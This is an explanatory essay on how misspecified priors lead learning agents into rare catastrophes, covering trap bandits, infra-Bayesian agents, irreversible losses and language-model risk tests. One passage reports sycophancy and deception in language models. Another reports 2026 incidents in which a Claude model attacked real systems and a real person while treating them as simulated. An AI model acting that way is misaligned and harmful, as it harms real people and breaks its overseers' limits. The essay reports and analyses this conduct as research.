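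In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the same theory to language models. In their account of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the model can't distinguish approval from accuracy, so approval for agreeing supports its belief that agreeing is right. They also argue that deception can persist however large the real penalties are, if the agent's world model leaves them out. They report that patterns of safe and unsafe behaviour in experiments on six model families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, matched the theory. Applying the theory this way assumes that a language model is a learner that fits a world model to its own data and then chooses the best action. If that is roughly right, raising the penalty for bad behaviour won't help while the model misrepresents that penalty, just as a larger loss wouldn't stop the learner that stores it as 0.

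### When an agent gives up a wrong model

If a model gave an accident a one-in-10,000 chance per pull and it happened every hundred pulls, a person would start to doubt the model. A Bayesian agent would not, because it only compares its models with one another and never checks whether all of them are bad. Fudenberg and colleagues (2017) suggest reading such results as describing what happens before the agent runs a separate test and rejects its model.

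*Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (Ba, 2025) studies an agent that has a current model and a rival and acts on one at a time. The agent tracks the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data so far under the rival divided by their probability under the current model. When the factor passes a threshold, the agent switches to the rival, and it can switch back if the factor later falls far enough.

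If the current model keeps mispredicting what the agent sees, a true rival will displace it. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) points out that the logarithm of the Bayes factor then grows in proportion to time. For example, the agent with the freak-accident model could have the true description of the arm as a rival and a switching threshold of 20. A catastrophe would multiply the factor by 100, so one within about the first 160 pulls would normally be enough to make the agent switch.

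The learner that stores −1000 as 0 would never switch models, because a rival that describes the trap correctly also predicts a stored 0 in 30% of pulls, so the Bayes factor stays at 1. In Ba's analysis, a wrong model is protected by correctly predicting whatever the agent sees under the actions the agent settles on, which Ba calls perfect asymptotic accuracy. A better test can't help such a learner unless someone also changes what it records.

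Switching models can also make things worse. Ba describes a reader who chooses among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and prefers the one that matches the true state of the world, which is in the centre. The reader's first model includes the truth, but the prior puts nearly all the weight on the state being on the left. The reader therefore chooses the left-leaning outlet, whose reports don't fit what the model predicts for a left-leaning world. The reader is then almost certain to switch to a rival model that excludes the truth but predicts that outlet's reports exactly, and to stay with it rather than correct the prior.

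A more sensitive test is not always better, either. Ba also considers a test that compares the best-fitting version of each model instead of averaging over the prior. A rival that contains the current model plus extra possibilities can never fit worse on this test, so an agent that adopts the rival never switches back. If the threshold is low enough, every model, even a correct one, has a rival of this kind that can displace it. Even with the ordinary Bayes factor, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* proves that for every model there is a rival that can displace it under some prior for that rival.

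All these tests require someone to supply a rival model that includes the missing loss. An alternative is to judge agents by what they actually earn. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) uses this approach to study when wrong models survive among agents whose payoffs depend on one another's play. In the trap bandit, where each agent plays alone, anyone who can see the real payoffs will quickly notice an agent that averages −9.3 per round.

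### Too much fear

In a safe world, a greedy agent with a risk belief of 0.99 takes the lower-paying arm. That arm's rewards are the same in both kinds of world, so the agent's risk belief never changes. The agent never pulls the other arm, and it would need about 770 pulls of that arm without a catastrophe to bring its risk belief below 0.04.

In the 2021 paper, Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a central bank deciding whether to peg its currency to the dollar or let it float. The bank thinks the probability of a speculative attack on a pegged currency is either 10%, which is the truth, or 90%. If it considers 90% likely enough, it lets the currency float. It then learns nothing about attacks on a pegged currency, so it lets the currency float forever, even though pegging would be better.

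Over 100 rounds, the fearful agent has far less expected regret than the overconfident agent. This reverses in a long game if the agent survives catastrophes. The overconfident agent's expected regret stops growing at 960 because a catastrophe corrects its prior. The fearful agent's regret keeps growing by 0.4 per round, passing 960 after 2,400 rounds and reaching 4,000 after 10,000.

Leike and Hutter showed how far this kind of error can go in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Their subject is AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and plans perfectly. AIXI's prior can't leave out a computable truth, so one might expect it to learn well whatever the exact weights. They construct a prior under which it doesn't, in these steps:

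1. Choose any computable policy π, however silly, and any ordinary prior ξ of the kind AIXI uses.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, the agent goes to "hell", where it receives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Mix the two, with a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

The mixture still gives every computable environment some weight. But while the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can weaken its belief in hell. Departing from π can earn reward only if ξ is right, and ξ has ε of weight for each unit on ν. If total reward can't exceed 1, departing is worth at most about ε to the agent, so it follows π as long as it expects more than that from doing so. The name "dogmatic prior" comes from this obedience to an arbitrary doctrine. As a corollary,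 every policy for an agent with a finite lifetime is what AIXI would do under some prior of this kind.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture ξ. It pairs each environment with a copy that sends the agent to hell if it departs from π, and gives the copy far more weight.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration such as Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem. The agent occasionally draws an environment without the hell, departs from π and finds that nothing terrible happens. One such departure is enough to refute a certain punishment, but a 1% chance of catastrophe per departure is much harder to refute. If a Thompson sampler in a safe world starts out 99% sure that this risk exists, it tries the better arm in about 1% of rounds at first, and each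 safe pull lowers its odds on the risk by only about 1%. It needs roughly 10,000 rounds to reach even odds. If the hell is real and certain, the agent can't recover from its first exploratory departure.

### What a general bound can promise

Simchowitz and colleagues ask how much reward Thompson sampling loses by using a wrong prior. Let H be the number of rounds and B the largest possible gap between the arms' mean rewards. Let ε now stand for the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. The loss in expected reward is then at most

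2H²εB.

If the priors differ by ε, the posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average in every later round. Thompson sampling chooses by drawing from the posterior, so the difference changes its choice in each round with probability at most 2ε. Over H rounds, the probability that the run goes differently at all is at most 2Hε, and a run that does loses at most HB.

With risky worlds at 99% and the agent's prior at 1%, ε is 0.98. The loss of 1,000 enters only through the means, so B is 9.6, compared with 0.4 if there were no catastrophes. Over 100 rounds, the bound is

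2 × 100² × 0.98 × 9.6 ≈ 188,000.

The agent can't lose more than 960 on average, and the bound is 196 times that, so it is uninformative. Over 100 rounds, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005, whatever the size of the loss. For the bound to guarantee a loss of no more than 10, the agent's probability of a risky world would have to be within about 0.005 percentage points of the true frequency, and an agent with an estimate that accurate would have little need for the guarantee.

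Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss grows with H²ε, so a better proof couldn't remove that growth from the general bound. Their construction needs many more arms than rounds, though, so a tighter bound for two arms remains possible. The loss in this example would still be large, because the agent with the wrong prior spends most of its rounds on the trap arm.

The bound also doesn't cover greedy agents, because it requires that an algorithm's choices change only a little when its beliefs do, and a greedy agent's choice flips at the threshold. Priors of 0.039 and 0.041 are almost the same, but an agent with the first pulls the higher-reward arm and an agent with the second avoids it. Averaged over many worlds, this flip changes the expected reward little, since the two arms have nearly equal expected value at that point. In a single world that turns out to be risky,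 however, it determines whether the agent is exposed to catastrophe.

### What each error looks like in a log

A useful log records the raw reward from the environment, the reward the learner stored, the risk belief, and the probability that the agent gave to each reward just before it arrived. The errors then leave different traces:

| Error | While nothing goes wrong | After a −1000 |
|---|---|---|
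| Too little weight on the risky world | Risk belief falls by about 1% of its value per pull | Risk belief jumps to 1 and the pulls stop |
| Zero weight on the risky world | Risk belief is exactly 0 | Division error or a reset to the prior, after which the pulls may continue |
| Loss stored as 0 | Estimate settles near 0.7 | Raw and stored rewards differ, and the pulls continue |
| Loss allowed only as a freak accident | Growing confidence in the wrong model | The agent gave the event a probability of 0.0001, and the pulls often continue |
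| Too much fear | Almost no pulls of the better-paying arm, and a constant risk belief | Does not arise |

Comparing predicted probabilities with what happened quickly shows that the freak-accident model is wrong. Three catastrophes in the first 300 pulls would be normal for the trap arm, but that model gives them a probability of less than one in 200,000. The same comparison doesn't work for the learner that stores the loss as 0, because only the raw rewards reveal its error. After 100 typical pulls, its recorded total is 70, while the true total is −930.

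When an agent's prior puts too little weight on the danger, its log before the first catastrophe looks just like that of a well-calibrated agent in a safe world. In 37% of risky runs, no catastrophe occurs in 100 pulls. The designer can look for the error before the first pull by comparing the prior with the threshold.

The fearful agent's log is ambiguous in the opposite way. A rightly cautious agent in a risky world would also record a steady average of 0.3 with no losses. More rounds won't resolve the ambiguity, because the agent never pulls the arm whose results could distinguish the two cases.

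## Testing agents on the trap bandit and reading the results

In a simulated trap bandit, the experimenter knows whether each agent's world is safe or risky, and so can score logs that would be ambiguous in practice. Aryal and colleagues tested three agents in such a simulation. Two are Bayesian, one greedy and the other using Thompson sampling. The third is an infra-Bayesian agent, which doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and instead rates each arm by its worst expected reward across safe and risky worlds. All three start out thinking that either arm is equally likely to pay better.

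Aryal and colleagues first tested the infra-Bayesian agent on four ordinary two-armed bandits. They gave it a single set of probabilities, so it had no worst case to consider, and ran it with the same random seeds as a Bayesian agent. The two agents' regret curves were identical. Any difference between them in the trap bandit should therefore come from how they handle the risk.

### The published results

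In the first setting, 99% of worlds were risky, and the Bayesian agents started with a risk belief of either 0.99 or 0.01. In the second, 1% of worlds were risky, and the Bayesian agents started at 0.01.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Starting risk belief | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
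| 99% | Greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The greedy agent's catastrophe rate is 16 times as high with the wrong prior as with the right one, and its median regret is more than 60 times as high. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior does about as badly. The infra-Bayesian agent matches the well-informed greedy agent in mostly risky worlds, but in mostly safe ones its median regret is 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy agent.

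### Turning regret back into pulls

The regret figures are easier to read as numbers of pulls. In a safe world, each pull of the lower-reward arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 40 there is equivalent to 100 pulls, and its median of 39.6 to 99. The game is therefore 100 pulls long, and the largest regret in risky worlds, 960, comes from 100 pulls of the trap arm at 9.6 each. Each trap pull adds 1000p − 0.4, where p is the chance of catastrophe, so p must be 0.01.

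The catastrophe rates provide a separate check. If the misled greedy agent pulls the trap arm until its first catastrophe, the chance that one occurs within 100 pulls is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634,

and the published rate is 0.650. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.005, which fits 200 runs per row. With 200 runs, chance alone would typically move a rate of 0.634 by about 0.034 in either direction, so the two figures agree well. (The paper links to a code repository, whose settings should confirm all three numbers.)

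The match between the median regret of 609.6 and the earlier figure of about 609 is a coincidence. The earlier figure is the mean regret of an agent that pulls until its first catastrophe. The median for such an agent is 69 pulls, or a regret of about 662, which is also within the published confidence interval for the median, 508.8 to 739.2.

Among misled agents, the highest regrets belong to the ones that had the best luck, so the 95th percentile of regret doesn't show the worst luck. This happens because regret ignores the rewards an agent actually receives. An agent that suffers the catastrophe on its first pull and then stops pulling the trap arm has a regret of 9.6, although its actual total reward is about −970. An agent that pulls the trap arm 100 times without a catastrophe has a regret of 960 and an actual total of about +70. Readers therefore need both regret, which measures how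 much danger an agent exposed itself to, and the catastrophe rate, which measures how often the catastrophe happened.

The well-informed agent has a catastrophe rate of 0.040, even though it starts out 99% sure that the better-paying arm is a trap, because it doesn't know which arm pays better. It picks one at random, then switches if the arm returns 1, which suggests that this is the better-paying arm, and stays if it returns 0. With these odds, the agent pulls the trap arm about three times per game on average, which gives about a 3% chance of catastrophe, or six runs in 200. The published rate corresponds to eight runs.

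A few agents have worse luck in this search because the trap arm gives them a string of zeros, which makes it look like the safe one. The 95th percentile of 144 corresponds to 15 trap pulls.

Thompson sampling with the right prior has a median of three trap pulls and a catastrophe rate of 0.075. It caused a catastrophe in 15 runs and the greedy agent in eight, a difference too small to rank the two agents. An experimenter would need about 700 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. But the gap between 0.040 and 0.650 is far too large to be due to chance.

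### What the comparison can and can't support

The infra-Bayesian agent and the well-informed greedy agent have identical results, down to the confidence intervals. In this test, planning for the worst case has the same effect as starting out 99% sure of the danger. Aryal and colleagues point out that the infra-Bayesian agent gets this result without committing to a probability, which matters if nobody has grounds for choosing one. The paper's title says that such agents "outperform" classical ones, but the advantage appears only against Bayesian agents whose prior underestimates the danger.

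The table would show this more clearly if it included a greedy agent with a risk belief of 0.99 in mostly safe worlds. That agent would avoid the higher-reward arm, as the infra-Bayesian agent does, and its median regret should also be about 39.6. The table would then compare cautious and confident agents in both kinds of world, with the infra-Bayesian agent among the cautious ones each time.

How much does the caution cost? The medians suggest that it is about a hundred times as expensive as confidence in mostly safe worlds. That comparison leaves out the danger almost entirely. Only 1% of those worlds are risky, so neither the median nor the 95th percentile reflects what happens in them. The averages do. With the numbers of the running example, they come out roughly as follows:

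| Average regret | Safe world | Risky world | 1% of worlds risky | 99% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent starting at 0.01 | 1 | 600 | 7 | 590 |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | 39 | 30 | 39 | 30 |

On average, the cautious agent loses five to six times as much as the confident agent in mostly safe worlds, while the confident agent loses about 20 times as much as the cautious one in mostly risky worlds. The two agents break even when about 6% of worlds are risky. Someone who thinks risky worlds are more common than that should prefer the cautious agent in a game of this length, even if they judge agents by average results rather than worst cases. As with the fearful agent earlier, the comparison shifts towards the confident agent in a much longer game with a recoverable catastrophe.

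Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with environments too complex for an agent to represent, where the true world is missing from its hypotheses. The trap bandit doesn't test this case, because the true world is always one of the four each agent considers. Aryal and colleagues say their implementation handles only finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, so testing a richer environment would require new methods as well as a new bandit.

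The search is also short because there are only two arms. Once the agent knows which arm gives the higher reward, it knows everything about the other one. With 20 arms, several of them traps, a cautious agent would have to try many more before it found a safe one, so its early exposure to the traps would be greater.

### Controls for a better test

A test using only risk beliefs of 0.01 and 0.99 can't show where between them behaviour changes. Adding starting beliefs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 would locate the change. Greedy agents starting at 0.02 or 0.03 should behave like the one at 0.01, and those starting at 0.05 or 0.1 should behave almost like the one at 0.99. Thompson sampling has no threshold, so its behaviour should change gradually as the starting belief rises. If the greedy agents' results also changed gradually, the experimenter should check the code for an error.

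A separate control should test the effect of the missing hypothesis by having the agents consider only safe worlds but play in risky ones. An infra-Bayesian agent with no risky world in its set has no catastrophe to guard against, so it should pull the trap arm as a Bayesian agent does. If the program ignores the reward of −1000, which is impossible in the worlds the agents consider, and lets them continue, their median regret would be about 950. They would average one catastrophe per run, with two or more in about a quarter of runs.

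The share of runs with a catastrophe would still be only about 0.63, close to the published 0.650 for an agent that leaves the arm after its first catastrophe. This share alone can't distinguish an agent that learns from a catastrophe from one that never does, so the experimenter should also report the number of catastrophes per run.

Thompson sampling already has some theory to test. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a bandit with two arms and two models, neither of which has to be correct, and derives the agent's long-run beliefs, choices and regret. The rewards have normally distributed noise, so no single reward is decisive. An experimenter could reproduce that case first, then add a rare large loss to see which predictions still hold.

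In an absorbing version, the run would stop at the first catastrophe. The greedy agents in the published test ignore the future, so they would make the same choices up to that point. The test needs at least one agent that plans ahead. Theory offers little guidance on what to expect. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls it a big open question what agents should do when there may be traps, and says neither theory has a good model of it.

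Counting trap pulls would also become misleading, because a catastrophe cuts the count short. An agent whose run ends on its third trap pull would look more careful than one that survives 50 of them. The experimenter can correct for this by comparing trap pulls per round survived, or by recording what the agent would have done had the run continued.

Adding a warning sign to the test would show whether an agent can use evidence of risk before a catastrophe happens. The inspector's report from the earlier example would work well, because a greedy agent with an initial risk belief of 0.01 should act on the report at the start but not after 20 pulls without a catastrophe. The log should include both the risk belief and the chosen arm, since an agent may update its belief without changing its choice.

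The last control is the earlier variant with a rarer and larger loss (10,000 with p = 0.001), which leaves the average loss per trap pull unchanged. The misled greedy agent would have a catastrophe in only about 9% of runs, but its median regret would rise from about 610 to about 950, because in most runs it would never incur the loss that makes it leave the trap arm. The agent would look much safer if judged only by its catastrophe rate.

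In a simulation, the experimenter can avoid this mistake by counting trap pulls and multiplying by the known risk. With a real system, nobody knows the risk of each action. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that plain sampling from a language model rarely produces severe failures, and that the resulting estimates can be badly wrong. Its method changes the model's weights to make the failure more common, then uses the ratio of the original and changed models' probabilities to estimate how often the original would fail. The paper is motivated by scale, since a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run will happen many times if more than a billion people run agents continuously.

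### Language models and rare losses

Researchers have to infer from a language model's choices how it treats rare losses, because it has no explicit prior that they can set to 0.01. The closest test to the trap bandit is in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025). People and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, made 100 repeated choices between two options with unknown payoffs. One option always paid 0. The other paid +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, for an average of −0.1.

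After each choice, the player saw the payoffs of both options, so no player had to choose the risky option to learn about it. Each model played in two formats, one with an ordinary chat history and one in which each new prompt also listed every past choice and outcome. Horowitz and Plonsky ran 40 agents per model and format on each task.

They also reversed the signs, so that the risky option usually lost 1 and occasionally paid 10, for an average of +0.1. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the risky option.

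| | Usually +1, rarely −10 | Usually −1, rarely +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, full list of outcomes | 74 | 16 |
| Gemini, chat history | 85 | 14 |
| GPT, full list of outcomes | 90 | 33 |
| GPT, chat history | 82 | 49 |
| People | 71 | 28 |

The models mostly chose the risky option when the rare event was bad, but mostly avoided it in the second task, where the rare event was good. A general preference for risk therefore can't explain their choices. In both tasks, they acted as if the rare event mattered less than it did.

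Their choices from round to round suggest why. After a −10, nearly all the models avoided the risky option in the next round, then mostly returned to it in the round after that. In this task, a rule that picks whichever option had the better outcome in the previous round matched between 81% and 98% of the models' choices, compared with 67% of people's. This rule picks the risky option about 90% of the time, because that option's last outcome was usually +1. GPT with the full list of outcomes picked it exactly 90% of the time.

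These models have a different fault from the misled Bayesian agent, which one catastrophe corrects for good. They had about ten losses in 100 rounds, sometimes with the whole record in the prompt, and kept going back. In the running example, an agent that left the trap arm for one round after each catastrophe would still pull it in about 99% of rounds. Its regret would be about 95,000 over 10,000 rounds, and a better prior would hardly reduce it.

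It is unclear how far this carries over to current models. Both models were small and cheap even when Horowitz and Plonsky chose them. The stakes were also low, because always taking the risky option lowers the score by an average of 10 points over the whole game, compared with 930 for the trap arm. A 10% event is also likely to occur many times in 100 rounds, whereas the catastrophe in a trap bandit may not occur at all.

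There is similar evidence from a larger model of the same period. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) includes the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws cards from four decks. In the standard task, decks C and D have the same average payoff, but C has frequent small penalties and D has rare large ones. GPT-4o preferred deck D in all 19 versions of the prompt. Choosing D over C doesn't lower the average payoff in this task, but the preference would worry a designer if the rare penalty made D the worse choice.

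In another task from the same work, GPT-4o had to bet on which of two types of box hid a prize. It reliably picked the more common type but bet about the same amount whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. So a model can identify the more likely outcome and still fail to adjust its bet to how likely that outcome is.

Some newer tests measure a model's willingness to take a risk it has been told about. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives open-weight models the Columbia Card Task, in which a known number of loss cards lie among 32 face-down cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round, much like an absorbing catastrophe with known odds. The models play the "cold" format, choosing in advance how many cards to turn over. Because they get no feedback between cards, the task can't show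 whether a run of good cards would make them overconfident.

None of these designs combines an uncertain danger, a rare loss and feedback only on the chosen arm. An experimenter could get all three by giving a current model the trap bandit. The experimenter would describe both kinds of world in the prompt, tell the model that 1% of worlds are risky, and ask it to state the probability that its world is risky before each choice. After 100 pulls without a catastrophe, that probability should be just under 0.4% by Bayes' rule. Comparing the model's answer with this figure would distinguish a model that updates badly from one that updates well but chooses badly. A second version should leave out the description and let the model learn from outcomes alone, since people tend to underweight rare events they learn about from experience and overweight those they read about.

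Several incidents in 2026 raise the same question of whether a wrong belief drives a dangerous choice. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude model Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Anthropic at first attributed this to a mistaken belief, but in September it concluded that the model had discounted strong evidence. When researchers replayed one decision with added signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but harmful actions stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live stopped the original attack, and even then the model looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's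 July 2026 Security Incident*. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the person it was targeting was real. With 16 such edits, the model usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, yet it kept attacking in every replay. A wrong belief therefore explains at most some of this conduct. If a model says an attack would harm a real person and attacks anyway, a better prior won't fix it, because the model either gives the harm too little weight, which raises its threshold, or isn't acting on the belief it states.

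## When the first catastrophe is final

In the recoverable bandit, the catastrophe is also the agent's best evidence, which it can use in every later round. If the catastrophe is final, the agent gets the same evidence but has no later choices in which to use it.

While the agent can still act, its only evidence comes from pulls without a catastrophe, which make it more confident that the arm is safe even when it isn't. Suppose 1,000 agents with a risk belief of 0.01 pull the trap arm for 100 rounds in a risky world. About 634 of them end in the absorbing state. The other 366 are still running and are more confident than before that the arm is safe. Anyone who looks only at those 366 will see growing confidence and no accidents.

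Others can still learn from a final catastrophe. A designer who hears about the 634 can correct the rest. That doesn't help if there is only one agent, or if the catastrophe stops everyone.

### Heaven or Hell

The standard proof that trial and error can fail uses two actions and two worlds, and the agent's first choice is permanent. In World 1, action A leads to Heaven, where the agent earns 1 in every round, and action B leads to Hell, where it always earns 0. In World 2, A leads to Hell and B leads to Heaven.

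Let q be the probability that the agent chooses A. It has seen nothing before it chooses, so q is the same in both worlds. Over T rounds, its expected regret is

World 1: (1 − q)T

World 2: qT.

These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the two worlds, whatever q is. A longer game doesn't help, because the regret grows with it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a set of worlds learnable if some family of policies has average regret that goes to zero in every world as the agent looks further ahead. By that definition, these two worlds are not learnable together. The proof uses only the agent's lack of evidence, so more memory or computing power wouldn't change the result.

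In the absorbing trap bandit, the agent can't rely on noticing the danger in time, even though one arm is harmless and the other usually takes many pulls to do its damage. Quiet pulls never raise the agent's risk belief, however many it sees. The share of zeros among quiet pulls does differ slightly between worlds (29.3% in a risky world and 30% in a safe one), but measuring that difference takes thousands of pulls, and the trap arm ends the game after 100 on average.

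An agent with low regret in a safe world has to keep pulling the higher-reward arm as long as no catastrophe occurs, so it will do the same in a risky world until the catastrophe. The table shows this for a 1,000-round game in which the agent pulls the higher-reward arm a set number of times, then switches to the other arm for good. If a catastrophe occurs, the agent earns nothing in the remaining rounds.

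| Planned pulls | Regret in a safe world | Chance of ruin in a risky world | Regret in a risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 | 15 |
| 50 | 380 | 39% | 115 |
| 100 | 360 | 63% | 172 |
| 500 | 200 | 99% | 244 |
| 1,000 | 0 | almost 100% | 245 |

(The 15 in the first row is what the agent gives up by not gambling in the last 85 rounds.)

A short trial is a poor tradeoff here because the first 100 pulls remove a tenth of the regret in a safe world but cause about two thirds of the possible damage in a risky one.

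An option to do nothing doesn't remove the difficulty either. Liaw and Plaut prove this for an agent that either commits to a risky action or abstains in each round. Suppose there are T rounds, and every input is at distance T from anything familiar. The reward for committing might always be 1, or it might be 1 − LT, where L limits how fast rewards can change with distance. The agent can learn which is true only by committing, and its first attempt loses LT − 1 in the bad case. If it never commits, it gives up a total reward of T in the good case. When both cases are equally likely, its average regret grows in proportion to T whether or not it ever commits. Abstaining keeps the agent safe, and Liaw and Plaut recommend it in every round when inputs are this unfamiliar, but it can't also guarantee low regret.

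### What the usual guarantees assume

Many learning algorithms do have proofs of low regret, and those proofs are correct. They rest on assumptions that exclude Hell.

A common assumption is that someone resets the agent after each episode. In a long series of 1,000-round absorbing games in a risky world, a misled agent that remembers earlier games probably loses most of the available reward in the first game, earning about 70 instead of the 300 available from the other arm. It then knows about the trap, so over 100 games that one mistake reduces its total reward by less than 1%.

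Another assumption is that some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. The agent can then leave hell, and the reward it loses while finding the way out shrinks relative to the length of the game. For bandits, the corresponding assumption is that rewards are bounded. Liaw and Plaut show that if losses have no limit and inputs can be extreme enough, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. Standard bandit algorithms often commit in this way because they start by trying every arm once.

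Some proofs instead change the goal and compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because every action available to it is equally bad.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) argues that assuming every mistake is reversible is unlike other simplifying assumptions. An algorithm often works nearly as well when its assumptions are slightly false. For example, one that expects a certain kind of random noise usually does only a little worse with another kind. But an algorithm that expects every mistake to be reversible has no reason to avoid irreversible ones, so it may fail completely when it meets one.

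*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* groups the ways out of the Heaven-or-Hell problem under three headings:

- **Recoverable errors.** This covers resets, worlds without dead ends, and judging the agent only from where it has landed.
- **Prior knowledge.** The agent may know exactly which actions are catastrophic, or it may have one policy that it knows to be safe.
- **Outside help.** The agent can ask a mentor what to do.

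Liaw and Plaut include a safe fallback action as a separate item in a similar list. Earlier methods with a fallback usually assume that one step can do only limited harm and that the fallback satisfies the safety limit by a known margin. The agent can then use some of that margin to explore. But a single pull of an absorbing trap arm can do more harm than any such margin allows. Liaw and Plaut's agent instead tries the risky action only on inputs close enough to ones where that action already works.

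All of these add something missing from the two-world proof. But those under the first heading change the problem, so a designer whose system can suffer a final loss has to rely on those under the other two.

### An agent that must try everything

Judging an agent only by how well it does from its current situation onward is a very lenient standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that requiring an agent to meet even this standard in every possible world is dangerous.

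An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position approaches zero. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Cohen and colleagues consider agents with this guarantee in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and nobody restarts the agent. They also assume that the true environment contains no Heaven, which means that no course of action brings the agent's future value arbitrarily close to the maximum.

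The proof starts from a plan that the agent has repeated chances to carry out. Suppose the agent stops after n attempts. There is another computable environment that behaves identically until the agent tries the plan again, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never tries again, so it has the same experience in both environments. In the second one, it keeps passing up the maximum reward, so it isn't optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every attempt.

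Suppose that some plan would destroy the agent with probability at least ε each time, and that recognisable chances to carry it out keep coming. The probability that the agent survives n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows. So with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. The theorem covers any event, not just destruction. In the weak version, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

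Such agents exist in theory. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed the first one known to meet the strong standard in all computable environments, provided it doesn't become ever more farsighted. They call it Inq, for "inquisitive", because it explores more when it expects to learn more. A form of Thompson sampling meets the weak standard. The destruction result applies to both agents even if the world contains a Heaven.

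The theorem doesn't establish when ruin will occur, and it can take a very long time. Suppose an agent in the absorbing trap bandit pulls the trap arm with probability 1/t in round t. It would pull the arm infinitely often if it survived, so ruin is eventually certain. But its chance of ruin is only about 13% after a million rounds and reaches 50% after roughly 10^30. For a system with a limited working life, how often it explores matters far more than whether it ever stops exploring.

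In the 2020 paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump to rule out that possibility.

A Bayesian agent that plans ahead doesn't have to keep exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second action is worth trying at the start, because the expected value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Further attempts then aren't worth the lost reward, so the agent stops trying,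 perhaps wrongly. Cohen and colleagues think this kind of behaviour is reasonable when exploring can be fatal.

Giving up exploration doesn't protect the misled agent in the trap bandit. The agent pulls the trap arm because it believes that arm is best, so it would do so even if it never explored.

### When losses drain a budget

Survival bandits lie between the recoverable and the absorbing cases. Losses use up a budget, and play ends only when the budget is gone, so the agent can learn from small losses. Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019) introduced the problem in *Open Problem* and asked, among other things, how to define regret for it.

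Riou and colleagues define the probability of ruin as the chance that the budget ever reaches zero or less. Over a long game, an agent's expected total reward is roughly its probability of survival multiplied by what it would earn without the budget limit. If one policy is a percentage point more likely to survive than another, it gains about 1% of the reward for the entire game, however long that is. Ordinary bandit algorithms treat early mistakes as a fixed loss that matters less as more rounds are played, but here an early mistake can end the game.

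Ordinary regret is the wrong target here because it compares the arms' average rewards and doesn't count the rounds lost to ruin. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (2021) proposes adding the expected loss from ruin to the usual formula. Riou and colleagues prove that even with a suitable definition of regret, for every policy there is some set of arms on which another policy earns more, by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game. They therefore aim for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy can do better on some sets of arms without doing worse on others.

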